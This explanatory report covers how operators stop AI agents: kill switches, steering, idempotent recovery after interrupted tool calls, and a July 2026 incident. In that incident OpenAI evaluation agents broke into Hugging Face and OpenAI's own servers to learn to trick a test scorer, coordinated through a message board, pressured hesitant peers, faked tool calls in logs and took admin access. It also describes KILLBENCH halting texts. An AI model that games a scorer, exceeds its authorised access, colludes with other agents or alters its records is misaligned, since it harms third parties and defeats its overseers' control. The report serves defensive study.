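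Even an accurate figure in milliseconds covers only the last part of the time to stop. Suppose the agent makes two payments a minute and the shop takes 30 minutes to notice the wrong refunds. By then the agent has made 60 payments. A switch that takes five seconds allows, on average, only a sixth of a payment more than one that acts immediately, so a faster switch would hardly reduce the loss.

Speed matters much more when software triggers the stop. An automatic block could have saved PocketOS's database if somebody had written a rule against the deletion beforehand. The refund agent is harder to catch this way because it may pay the wrong customer through the approved payment service, with the approved credential, without crossing any boundary. Hardwareluxx also considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, since detection depends on the operator's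 rules and the monitoring as well as the hardware.

### When to stop, and which agent

In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, raised the same problem about CrowdStrike's product. He called a kill switch a brake, but said "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He considers it harder to know in time which agent to stop, and to prove afterwards what the agent did.

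MuleSoft's answer is to make mistaken stops cheap, so that operators can act on a suspicion. A short calculation shows how far this helps. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, *D* the damage that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping it if it is healthy. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose a timely stop would prevent £400 of wrong refunds. If the shop can stop the agent only by shutting down a machine with twelve healthy agents on it, an unnecessary stop might also cost £400, so the shop should wait until misbehaviour is at least 50% likely. If it can pause just the one agent, and an unnecessary pause costs £20, the threshold falls to 20 / 420, or about 5%. A narrow, reversible stop therefore justifies earlier action, provided that the restore works as cleanly as MuleSoft claims.

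The shop still has to estimate *p*, because the switch doesn't provide it. Sherlock suggested to IT Brew that operators watch the gateway for sudden rises in calls, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian already monitors the instructions an agent receives, what it communicates and what it executes. But at the same conference CrowdStrike announced plans to buy Fiddler, whose software helps customers see what each agent did and why. This suggests that CrowdStrike also sees room for improvement.

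Finding the right agent depends partly on record-keeping. If ten agents share one payment key, operators cannot tell from the payment service's log which of them made a wrong payment, and revoking the key stops all ten. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommended in IT Brew that companies list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity. Operators can then revoke a single identity through the controls their cloud provider already offers.

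An automatic trigger would stop an agent without waiting for a person. TechRadar mentions a Trust3 AI product that can do this when an agent's security score falls below a set level. CrowdStrike leaves the decision to an administrator, which protects against false alarms but delays the stop until that person notices and decides. Automatic stops could be reasonable for a payment agent at night, but they are riskier when other services depend on the agent. IT Brew notes that it can also be unclear whether the software's maker or the customer has the authority to stop an agent, a question that legislators have begun to address.

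### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, the company wants an agent that an attacker has hijacked to be stopped automatically and at once, because people cannot react fast enough. But it considers agents that pursue their task too single-mindedly much more common, and thinks it is usually better to guide them back to the task.

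Check Point calls this steering. Software compares each planned action with the agent's original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and offers the agent a safe alternative. If the refund agent could not find an order and tried to pay a refund based on another customer's, the software would block the payment and suggest asking an employee to look up the order. A kill switch would also prevent the payment, but it would leave the customer's request unfinished. Check Point warns that users may start to look for ways around security systems that interrupt work too readily. The 5% threshold in the earlier example would do so, because about 19 of every 20 stops would interrupt a healthy agent.

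In Check Point's own research trials, steering agents by offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and the agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security mechanism. ETN gives no figures and describes the trials as a research experiment, not a performance test of a commercial product. The result is also only indirect evidence for steering's main use, because it concerns attacks and Check Point recommends steering chiefly for agents that nobody has attacked.

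Steering also depends on recognising a dangerous action, so Parnes's objection applies to it too. A £40 refund to the wrong customer looks much like a £40 refund to the right one, and software that compares the payment with the task may allow both. When the software recognises the danger, it has to block the action, because a suggestion would leave the decision to the model. Check Point agrees that operators still need a kill switch. The shop could steer the refund agent after an isolated mistake, and stop it if it keeps requesting payments that the software has refused.

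## Stopping in the middle of an action: a fault-injection experiment

An operator may stop an agent that has just sent a tool call and not yet received the reply. Suppose the online shop's agent decides that a customer should get a replacement kettle. It sends the ticket system an update that adds the line "ship one kettle" to her support ticket, and the warehouse ships a kettle for every such line. Half a second later, before any reply arrives, the shop kills the agent's process. The update may have been lost, taken effect, or still be on its way.

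The shop has three choices, and each has a drawback. If it sends the update again, the customer gets two kettles if the first update arrived. If it assumes the first update arrived, she gets none if that update was lost. If it does neither, it makes no new mistake, but she has to wait while an employee finds out what happened.

A restarted agent won't make this choice consistently. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs of Claude Sonnet 5 with the same task and the same fault, a $200 payment that went through but returned an error. In one run the agent looked up its payments and found that the money had arrived, but in the other it paid the same person again.

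### How an action passes through the safeguards

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime (the program that carries out an agent's tool calls) with several safeguards against this problem. The kettle update would pass through them in this order:

1. **Authorisation.** The runtime checks that the agent still has permission to make the update. If not, it sends nothing.
2. **Action ledger.** The runtime writes an entry for the update to disk and marks it "in flight" before sending anything. If the process dies now, the entry survives as a warning that an update may have gone out.
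3. **Idempotency key.** The runtime calculates a key from the action's identifier and content, and sends it with the update. The ticket system stores the key beside the change, so that it can recognise a repeat.
4. **Sealed evidence.** After the call, the runtime saves a record of it. As in MuleSoft's log, a code links each record to the previous one, and here the code also depends on a secret key.
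5. **Completion.** The runtime marks the ledger entry complete only once it has stored the sealed record.

Reconciliation happens only after an interruption. When the restarted runtime finds an entry that is still in flight, it looks for a sealed record of the call. If there is none, it checks the ticket system for evidence of whether the update took effect. If neither source establishes what happened, the action stays unresolved.

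### Ten faults and seven versions of the runtime

Xu collected 96 replies from two language models on 24 invented cases and reused them in every trial, so that differences between trials came from the safeguards, not the models. The replies contained only 42 distinct proposed actions. Each action added an alert, created or updated a ticket, or changed a case's state. The test ticket system recorded every effect separately from the runtime's ledger, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the runtime had recorded.

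Xu injected ten classes of fault:

| Point in the action | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the effect | Invalid or outdated permission; crash after the runtime creates the ledger entry; crash while the action is in flight |
| After the effect | Lost or delayed reply; crash before the ledger records completion; failure to save the evidence; failure to record completion |
| At other points | Pause and resume, or hard stop; second delivery of the same request; alteration of stored evidence |

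Xu tested four configurations against these faults. The simplest, "fail-open", carried out actions even without valid permission and kept no lasting record of them. The second, "fail-closed", refused actions that lacked valid permission. The third also stored permissions and an ordinary log on disk. The fourth, the full runtime, had all the safeguards described above. Xu also tested three ablations, versions of the full runtime with one part removed to show what that part contributes. One lacked the ledger and its related functions, one lacked reconciliation, and one lacked sealed evidence.

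Xu ran 7,513 trials on a Windows computer and the same number on a Linux cloud server. On each platform, 4,000 trials had no fault. The counts below are per platform, and those for the planned comparisons were the same on both.

### Preventing a repeat does not settle what happened

The configurations differed most clearly in how often they repeated an effect. Xu compared them in pairs, giving both the same action and fault. In 200 pairs where the fault was a crash after the effect or a second delivery of the request, the full runtime never repeated the effect, while each of the three simpler configurations repeated it in 117.

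That figure depends on the mix of actions. In a supplementary experiment with lost and delayed replies, the simpler configurations repeated 66 of 100 actions, and the full runtime repeated none. The simpler configurations repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change of case state, because the test system allowed a change only from the expected state and the second request failed. The shop's ticket system could do the same by adding the shipping line only to tickets marked "awaiting decision" and changing the mark in the same step. A second update would then do nothing, even without a key.

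Xu designed the supplement after seeing the original results, because the first trials had no reliable record that the reply faults had occurred. The two sets of results agree, but both use the same model replies.

Removing the ledger caused a different failure. In all 170 relevant trials, the ticket system had carried out the action but the runtime had no final record of it, which Xu calls an orphaned effect. The full runtime had no orphaned effects. Without the ledger, the runtime recovered without help in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version. It still repeated no effects, because the key was in place. This ablation removed four related functions at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters most.

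The third comparison gives the paper its title. With reconciliation switched off, the runtime again repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The shop would have the same problem if it used a key without reconciliation. The customer's ticket would have exactly one shipping line, but the shop's records would still list the update as in flight, and an employee who relied on them might send a second kettle by hand.

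The full runtime, which seals its evidence, detected all 89 confirmed alterations of its records, while the version without sealing detected none. But when Xu made attempts to save evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the runtime would not mark an action complete without its record. The shop would have to decide beforehand whether to stop refunds when a disk is full.

The safeguards also slowed the runtime to about one-seventh of the fail-open version's speed, from 20.6 actions a second to 3.0 on Windows and from 319 to 42 on Linux. Checking permission did not cause the slowdown, since the second configuration blocked every unauthorised action and was no slower than the first. Storing permissions and a log on disk roughly halved the speed. Three actions a second is 180 a minute, which is far more than a refund agent is likely to need but too few for a system that handles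 thousands of small updates a minute.

### Pauses and hard stops

Xu included pauses and hard stops, the class of faults closest to a kill switch, to see whether the runtime would recover from them and whether it would wrongly block legitimate work. But the paper gives no separate result for this class, and some of its conditions remained "unknown" for lack of evidence.

The crash trials are the nearest substitute for trials in which an operator stops the agent. They ended the process at chosen points, and the ticket system cannot distinguish a crashed process from one an operator killed, so the results should also apply to a hard stop of the process. They apply less well to a pause or a block at a gateway, since both leave the process alive. A paused process, for example, may send an old request when it resumes.

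Other limits affect the whole experiment. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, although Xu has submitted a later version with additional authors to a journal. The data and code are not public. Xu built all the configurations and the test target, and holds a patent on a related system. Each trial ran on a single machine against a ticket system that honoured the idempotency key, which an outside company's service may not do.

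The 7,513 trials are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they repeat a few cases many times. The supplement's comparison of the full and fail-open versions used 100 pairs from 12 cases. The full version did better in eight cases and equally well in four. If there were no real difference, the chance of all eight favouring the same version would be about 0.8%, by Xu's rough calculation. A test that treats every trial as independent gives a probability of less than one in a quintillion. Some of the differences follow from the design. For example, a runtime without a ledger can't have a final ledger entry. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanisms do different jobs, but its percentages don't predict how often a real agent would fail.

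### When the restarted agent writes a new request

In Xu's trials, the repeated request was identical to the first. A restarted agent, however, generates its next step again and may write "please send a new kettle" instead. Under Xu's scheme, the new content would produce a new key, and the ticket system would accept both updates.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied this using recorded runs from AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. The agents wrote short programs that sometimes failed partway, after some of their actions had taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did further harm. It repeated an effect in 20 cases, deleted something in four, and did something new and wrong in six, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Adjusted for how the cases were sampled, the rate was 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Nearly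 all the cases came from a shopping app and more than half from one small model, so the rate could be quite different for other apps and models.

In a small pilot of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had the model supply the idempotency keys. This did not measurably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it tried again. Keys calculated only from a request's content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, but they would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 cases. For example, a customer who returns two identical kettles is owed two £40 refunds, and a key based on content alone would block the second.

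It is safer for the runtime to save the original request with its key and resend it unchanged. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found that this works even when the first request arrives late. There were no duplicates in the 432 cases where the agent reused the original key, but there was a duplicate in each of the two cases where it made up a new key.

A key also stops protecting the shop once the service deletes it. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each service set how long it keeps them. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses 24 hours by default. With that default, if the shop stops its agent on Friday at 6 p.m. and restarts it 63 hours later, on Monday at 9 a.m., the ticket system would treat the old key as new. The period can be much shorter. In *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating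 Irreversible State Transitions* (2026), a service carried out a request, but the sender received an error and repeated the request eight seconds later. The developers fixed this by recognising repeats within 30 seconds, which would not catch a request repeated after a restart the next morning.

Reconciliation can fail if the agent checks too early. If the update is still on its way, a search of the ticket shows no shipping line, just as it would if the update were lost. *RetryBench* (2026) adds a third possibility, that the line exists but the search cannot find it yet. Li found that when only the reply to a request was lost, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases, because they checked before it arrived.

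Waiting helps if the operator knows the longest possible delay. In Li's simulation, requests that took 90 seconds to arrive caused almost no duplicates if the software waited two minutes before checking. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait produced the right result in only 84% of cases. Automatically attaching an idempotency key to every action produced the right result in 94% of cases, with an average total time of 1.5 minutes.

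### Undoing actions and resuming work

Some services accept no keys, and some actions turn out to be unwanted even though they happened exactly once. In either case, an operator can take a compensating action, which offsets the original. Engineers often organise these as a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a long job split into small transactions, each with an operation that can undo it. For the kettle, the shop might reserve one in the warehouse, book a courier and then email the customer. If it abandons the job after booking the courier, it cancels the booking and then releases the kettle.

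Compensating for an action is also risky while its outcome is unknown. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of refunding a payment that never went through. The shop should find out what happened before it undoes anything, or use a cancellation that the service carries out only if it finds the original action.

The compensating action is itself a tool call, so it can fail or lose its reply (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email, which the shop can only follow with a correction. Even a successful cancellation may come too late, because the warehouse could read the ticket and ship the kettle before the shop removes the line.

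The second established remedy is durable execution. The software saves each completed step and, after a crash, continues from the last one saved. For an agent, it can also save the model's replies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a retry can then reuse a stored reply, which would prevent the agent from rewording the kettle update.

But durable execution alone cannot guarantee that an outside action happens only once. If the software crashes after the ticket system adds the line but before the software saves the step, it will run the step again. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that a formal proof about one such system, Durable Functions, leaves out external calls for this reason. The agent's program therefore still needs a key or a reconciliation where it calls the outside service.

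Products also differ in what they do when they resume. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks without a language model. CrewAI reran completed actions, although its documentation says it does not. LangGraph preserved completed work after a planned interruption but repeated some of it after a sudden kill. LlamaIndex Workflows can also repeat earlier work, but its documentation warns developers to make that work safe to repeat. The paper is a single-author preprint and covers particular versions, so operators should repeat the test on the version they use.

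How an operator stops a durable job also matters. Temporal, a widely used durable-execution system, lets the operator either cancel a job or terminate it. Temporal's *Cancellation* recommends cancelling in most cases because, unlike terminating, it gives the program a chance to clean up. But an activity (Temporal's name for a step such as a tool call) receives a cancellation only when it reports that it is still running. One that never reports continues to the end, according to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*. Terminating the job doesn't necessarily stop the activity either. An answer in the company's forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* explains that the server closes the job without notifying the machines doing the work, so tasks already under way continue, and the shop could see "terminated" on its screen while the kettle update is still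 going out.

### Checks before restarting a stopped agent

These results suggest an order of work for the shop before it lets the agent run again:

1. **Confirm that the old run has ended.** The shop should check the process, its sub-agents and any tasks on other machines, then allow only one process to resume the work. In Khan's tests, when several processes resumed the same paused job at once, almost every one of them carried out the action that was waiting for approval.
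2. **List the unfinished actions.** The ledger is the best source, followed by the logs of a tool gateway. The agent's own account is a poor one. In Li's experiment, agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.
3. **Reconcile each action with the outside service.** The shop should use a query that returns current data rather than a search index that lags behind, and wait until no old request could still arrive. If the service gives no limit on that delay, finding nothing does not prove that the action failed.
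4. **Settle each entry.** If the shipping line is there, the shop marks the update complete. If the update definitely failed, the shop resends the saved request. If the outcome is still unknown, it can resend only if the service still remembers the key. Otherwise the action should stay blocked until a person decides.
5. **Check permissions again.** Approvals may have expired during the stop, and an approval that the agent has already used should not cover a second action. Revocation can still stop a request that the service has already accepted, but only if the service checks permission again before carrying it out, as Zhu and colleagues point out.
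6. **Tell the agent what happened.** The shop should add the reconciled results to the agent's history, or the model will plan its next step as if the update were still unanswered. It should also test whether its framework repeats completed steps on resuming.
7. **Limit the first actions after the restart.** A check for duplicates would miss the deletions and wrong orders that Trofimov and Novikov found. The shop could require approval for the first few actions and compare their results with the original task.

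The fourth check leaves the hardest decision to a person. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a system that blocks unresolved actions by default but lets an operator declare one abandoned and try again, and records that decision. If *k* actions were in flight at the crash, retrying them can cause at most *k* repeats, so the operator can work out the worst case beforehand. For one kettle, the worst case is a £40 loss, and the shop might reasonably send another rather than keep the customer waiting. For fifty refunds of £400, it is £20,000, which would justify calling the bank first.

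## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: stopping agents whose operator is unknown

The online shop owns its refund agent, so it can end the process, revoke the payment key or ask the bank what went through. A company attacked by someone else's agents can do much less. In July 2026, several hundred agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face shut them out without knowing who ran them. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and did not connect them to the intrusion until a week later.

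Most of the evidence about the operator's response comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On the same day METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs during six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its repairs, so their work is independent evidence of what the agents did but not of how well OpenAI responded.

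### Two investigations of the same agents

The table combines the two companies' accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and resume the tests |
| 11 July | Agents obtain the first confidential data at 04:38 | The tests continue |
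| 13 July | The company cuts off the agents' access | |
| 16 July | It announces the intrusion, with the operator unknown | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert arrives at 12:03; staff start to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | It confirms a match between credentials that both companies have found | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks all new ExploitGym runs |
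| 21 July | | It announces that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | | It shuts down the main model and its relatives |

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

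### How Hugging Face ended the intrusion

Hugging Face first noticed the agents through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed the access they had set up, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These measures work against any intruder, so the company didn't need to identify the operator first. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied support 13 July as the date the agents lost access.

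The attack had already weakened by then. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers do not know why. Hugging Face's measures closed off its systems, but these unexplained endings may have contributed more to the fall in activity before 13 July.

Shutting the agents out also did not stop them from working elsewhere. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a group of research machines, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A victim can protect its own systems, but only someone who controls the agents or the services they depend on can stop them from trying another target.

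Hugging Face also used analysis agents of its own to work out what the attacking agents had done. They went through the record of the attack, more than 17,000 events, and completed in hours what the company says would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models over the internet, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack commands in the log. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before an incident.

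Hugging Face had no known operator to contact, so it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### How OpenAI found and stopped its agents

OpenAI began stopping the agents before it knew of any connection with Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests on OpenAI's own research network. Staff traced the requests to ExploitGym and started ending its runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

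The agents did further damage during that time. At 14:43 they read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring software. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the software. At 16:48 one of the agents created an administrator account. Staff deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began ending the runs.

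OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. If it already had the server's name when OpenAI first contacted it on 17 July, the two companies could have identified the operator then by exchanging a few technical details, two days before the agents read OpenAI's passwords.

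Eight days and 13 hours passed between the first confirmed theft of Hugging Face's data and the first stop at OpenAI. For about 97% of that time, OpenAI did not know that anything needed stopping. It had the technical capacity to end its test runs throughout, so better switches alone would have saved little time. This differs from the pattern Perez found in a review of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by language models. Roughly 80% of those incidents had no stop at all, and when nobody stopped a harmful agentic system, it was mostly because the technical capacity to do so was missing.

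### Alerts that lead to a decision

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages in the same way, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of that response did not understand the importance of the messages, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

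OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of what models write while they reason (chain-of-thought monitoring). Software checks this text and the agents' tool calls for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes the same changes, its success on the July transcripts is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

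Responders were already looking at the right evaluation on 27 June and let it run, so an earlier page might not have led to an earlier stop. OpenAI's new rule for deciding when to pause may matter more than its new monitoring. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, uncertainty did not lead to a stop. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

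After the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, such a rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the passwords. But staff could have met that deadline only if they had known which runs to pause. The alert identified unusual activity by internal accounts, which staff connected with ExploitGym only later.

Hugging Face has also changed its alerts and now wants a severe one to page somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion took place over a weekend, so slow paging may have delayed the company's response, although it doesn't say by how much.

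### Identifying an agent from inside and outside

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the internal server. As with ten refund agents that share a payment key, nobody could tell from a log entry alone which run had caused it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. It is also building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Responders could then stop every ExploitGym run without first listing its machines.

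Hugging Face had a harder problem, because the requests reached it through other people's accounts and services. It could see which credential an agent had used, but that credential belonged to a user uninvolved in the attack. If every agent's requests had included a signed label naming its operator, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. But the label can be lost when an agent sends requests through someone else's service, and a criminal would leave it off. Labels would help most with well-meaning operators whose agents misbehave openly.

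An operator that keeps good records can find its own agents without such a label. Once a victim publishes a stolen credential's identifier or the address of a suspicious account, the operator can search its logs for a match. OpenAI had the agents' messages on its server throughout the attack, including posts about Hugging Face credentials, but it did not search them for a connection when Hugging Face made its announcement.

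The transcripts were imperfect evidence even afterwards. They did not include times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them and checked the estimates against 20 tool calls with known times. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because an agent's container (its isolated working environment) sometimes reset and erased the recent record.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agent had faked tool calls, so the record showed one command when the machine had run another. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts may concern different records, but companies and investigators need a log that agents cannot alter, which a gateway outside the agent's environment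 could keep.

### Stopping a group that shares its notes

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the internal server between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In a subset of 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in the same experiments never used the board. OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. Because the agents did not all run at once, responders had to prevent new runs and remove whatever old ones had left behind, as well as end the processes that were still running.

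The message board was the most important thing that outlived individual runs. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, so a new agent could continue the work of one that had ended. OpenAI had already erased an earlier board by accident when it rebuilt the server in July, but the agents set up another within about two days of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

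Some agents also left behind programs to send information to the board after the agents had stopped. When such an agent submitted its answer to the test, its program collected details about the scorer and sent them to the other agents. A program like this may keep running if an operator ends only the agent's loop.

OpenAI's responders therefore acted at several layers. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from starting and initially blocked all outgoing network access from the research workloads. They also saved the files that agents had left in the account at the other company, then removed them from public view. They rebuilt the affected machines because an agent with full control of a machine may have left changes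 that are hard to find.

Finally, OpenAI stopped the model itself. By 23 July it had reported that every workload of the main model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it ended all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version still running, with little traffic. Stopping the model completely took ten days from the alert on 19 July, even though OpenAI owned the model and the machines.

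The company also delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, in which its most advanced models learn from rewards. The delay made sense because some of the behaviour had developed during training, so stopping the July agents would not have prevented a new model from learning it. OpenAI found that the rates of probing its systems and of sharing data without permission had risen over a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI decides case by case whether to restart a workload, and requires restricted environments, monitoring and review.

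### KILLBENCH: asking an unknown agent to stop

Hugging Face could close its own systems but could not end the agents' processes. It could control some of the text the agents received from its servers. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) investigates whether a victim could use such text to make an agent halt, and tests this on agents that browse websites with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. Lee, Kim and Park call the text an "external AI kill switch", but it works only if the model complies, so it is more like a typed "stop" than a switch that ends a process.

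Such a text can fail because the agent never receives it, or because the agent receives it and carries on. KILLBENCH measures only the second kind. It places the text in the second web page of every run, so any agent that has not already refused the task is sure to receive it. The measured halt rates are therefore upper limits for a real website, where an agent might skip the page or read only part of it.

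The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight areas, such as harassment, misinformation and collecting personal data, all worded to get past a model's usual refusals. It also has 250 legitimate tasks to show whether the halting text stops harmless agents. Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of halting text, ranging from a legal notice in ordinary prose to wording optimised by software. Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 each ran in three versions: a text-only agent, one that also processes images, and one with standing instructions to ignore attempts to halt it. A fifth model was a Qwen variant altered to remove its safety training.

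Each run has one of four outcomes. The agent refuses before it reaches the text, halts as soon as it reads it, halts after doing part of the task, or never halts. Suppose that 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start, 30 halt on reading the text, 10 halt later and 20 carry on to the end. (These figures are invented.) The text stopped only 30% of all agents immediately, but the fairer measure leaves out the 40 that never needed it:

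conditional halt rate = immediate halts / (all runs − early refusals) = 30 / 60 = 50%

Lee and colleagues compare how often harmless agents complete legitimate tasks with and without the text, then divide the drop in success rate by the share of malicious agents that halt immediately. If a text halts half of the malicious agents and lowers the success rate of harmless ones from 60% to 40%, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Legitimate success therefore falls by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of malicious agents halted.

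These results give websites little reason to rely on the texts. Whether an agent halts depends partly on chance and strongly on the model it uses, and all four texts also stopped legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues present the texts as starting points for research, not as protection ready for use. They measure only whether an agent stops, so an agent that continued but failed at its harmful task would count as not halted.

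### Would it have worked at Hugging Face?

The agents at Hugging Face differed from those in KILLBENCH, mostly in ways that make a halt less likely. About 95% of them used an internal OpenAI model that was trained for persistence and is not in the benchmark. The other 5% or so used GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the GPT-5.2 that Lee and colleagues tested. Halting varies so much between models that the KILLBENCH results cannot predict how often either model would have stopped.

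A halting text would also have been less certain to reach the model. A KILLBENCH agent reads web pages, whereas the agents at Hugging Face mostly exchanged data with its servers through programs they had written. Such a program can extract a credential from a server's reply and discard the rest, so the model may never see a halting text placed there. The message board would have reached far more agents, but it was on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face could not post to it.

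Even an agent that received the text might have continued. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a legitimate assignment from their operator and went beyond it, while KILLBENCH's agents start with harmful instructions. A model with a legitimate assignment might be more willing to stop when a warning reminds it of the assignment's limits. But many agents in July had already written such reminders to themselves. A legal notice would have added little for one agent, which wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while considering the attack on Hugging Face and then returned to its goal.

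Messages from other agents could also have counteracted the text. Agents sometimes paused when another asked them to, but one complained that its requests for a pause had gone unanswered. When an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. KILLBENCH does not include other agents that urge a hesitating agent to continue.

The size of the group is a further problem. Suppose a text halts each agent with probability *h*, independently of the others. Among 700 agents, the expected number still running is 700 × (1 − *h*), and the probability that all of them halt is *h*^700:

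| Halt rate per agent | Agents expected to continue | Chance that all 700 halt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 7 | About 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.7 | About 50% |

Agents that use the same model might react alike, so the real result could be closer to all of them stopping or none. But even a few that continue can do great harm if they have the others' notes, and new runs would add agents that have not read the text.

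Hugging Face would also have to avoid stopping its customers' agents, which read the same site. It could send the text only to connections it suspects, but once it can tell which ones belong to the intruder, it can block them whether or not the model complies. The text has one advantage over a block: an agent that obeys it may stop altogether instead of moving on to another company. For a victim with no operator to call, the text might be worth adding to a reply that refuses access, as long as the refusal still works when the agent ignores the text.

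## Who may order a stop: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the laws on shutdown

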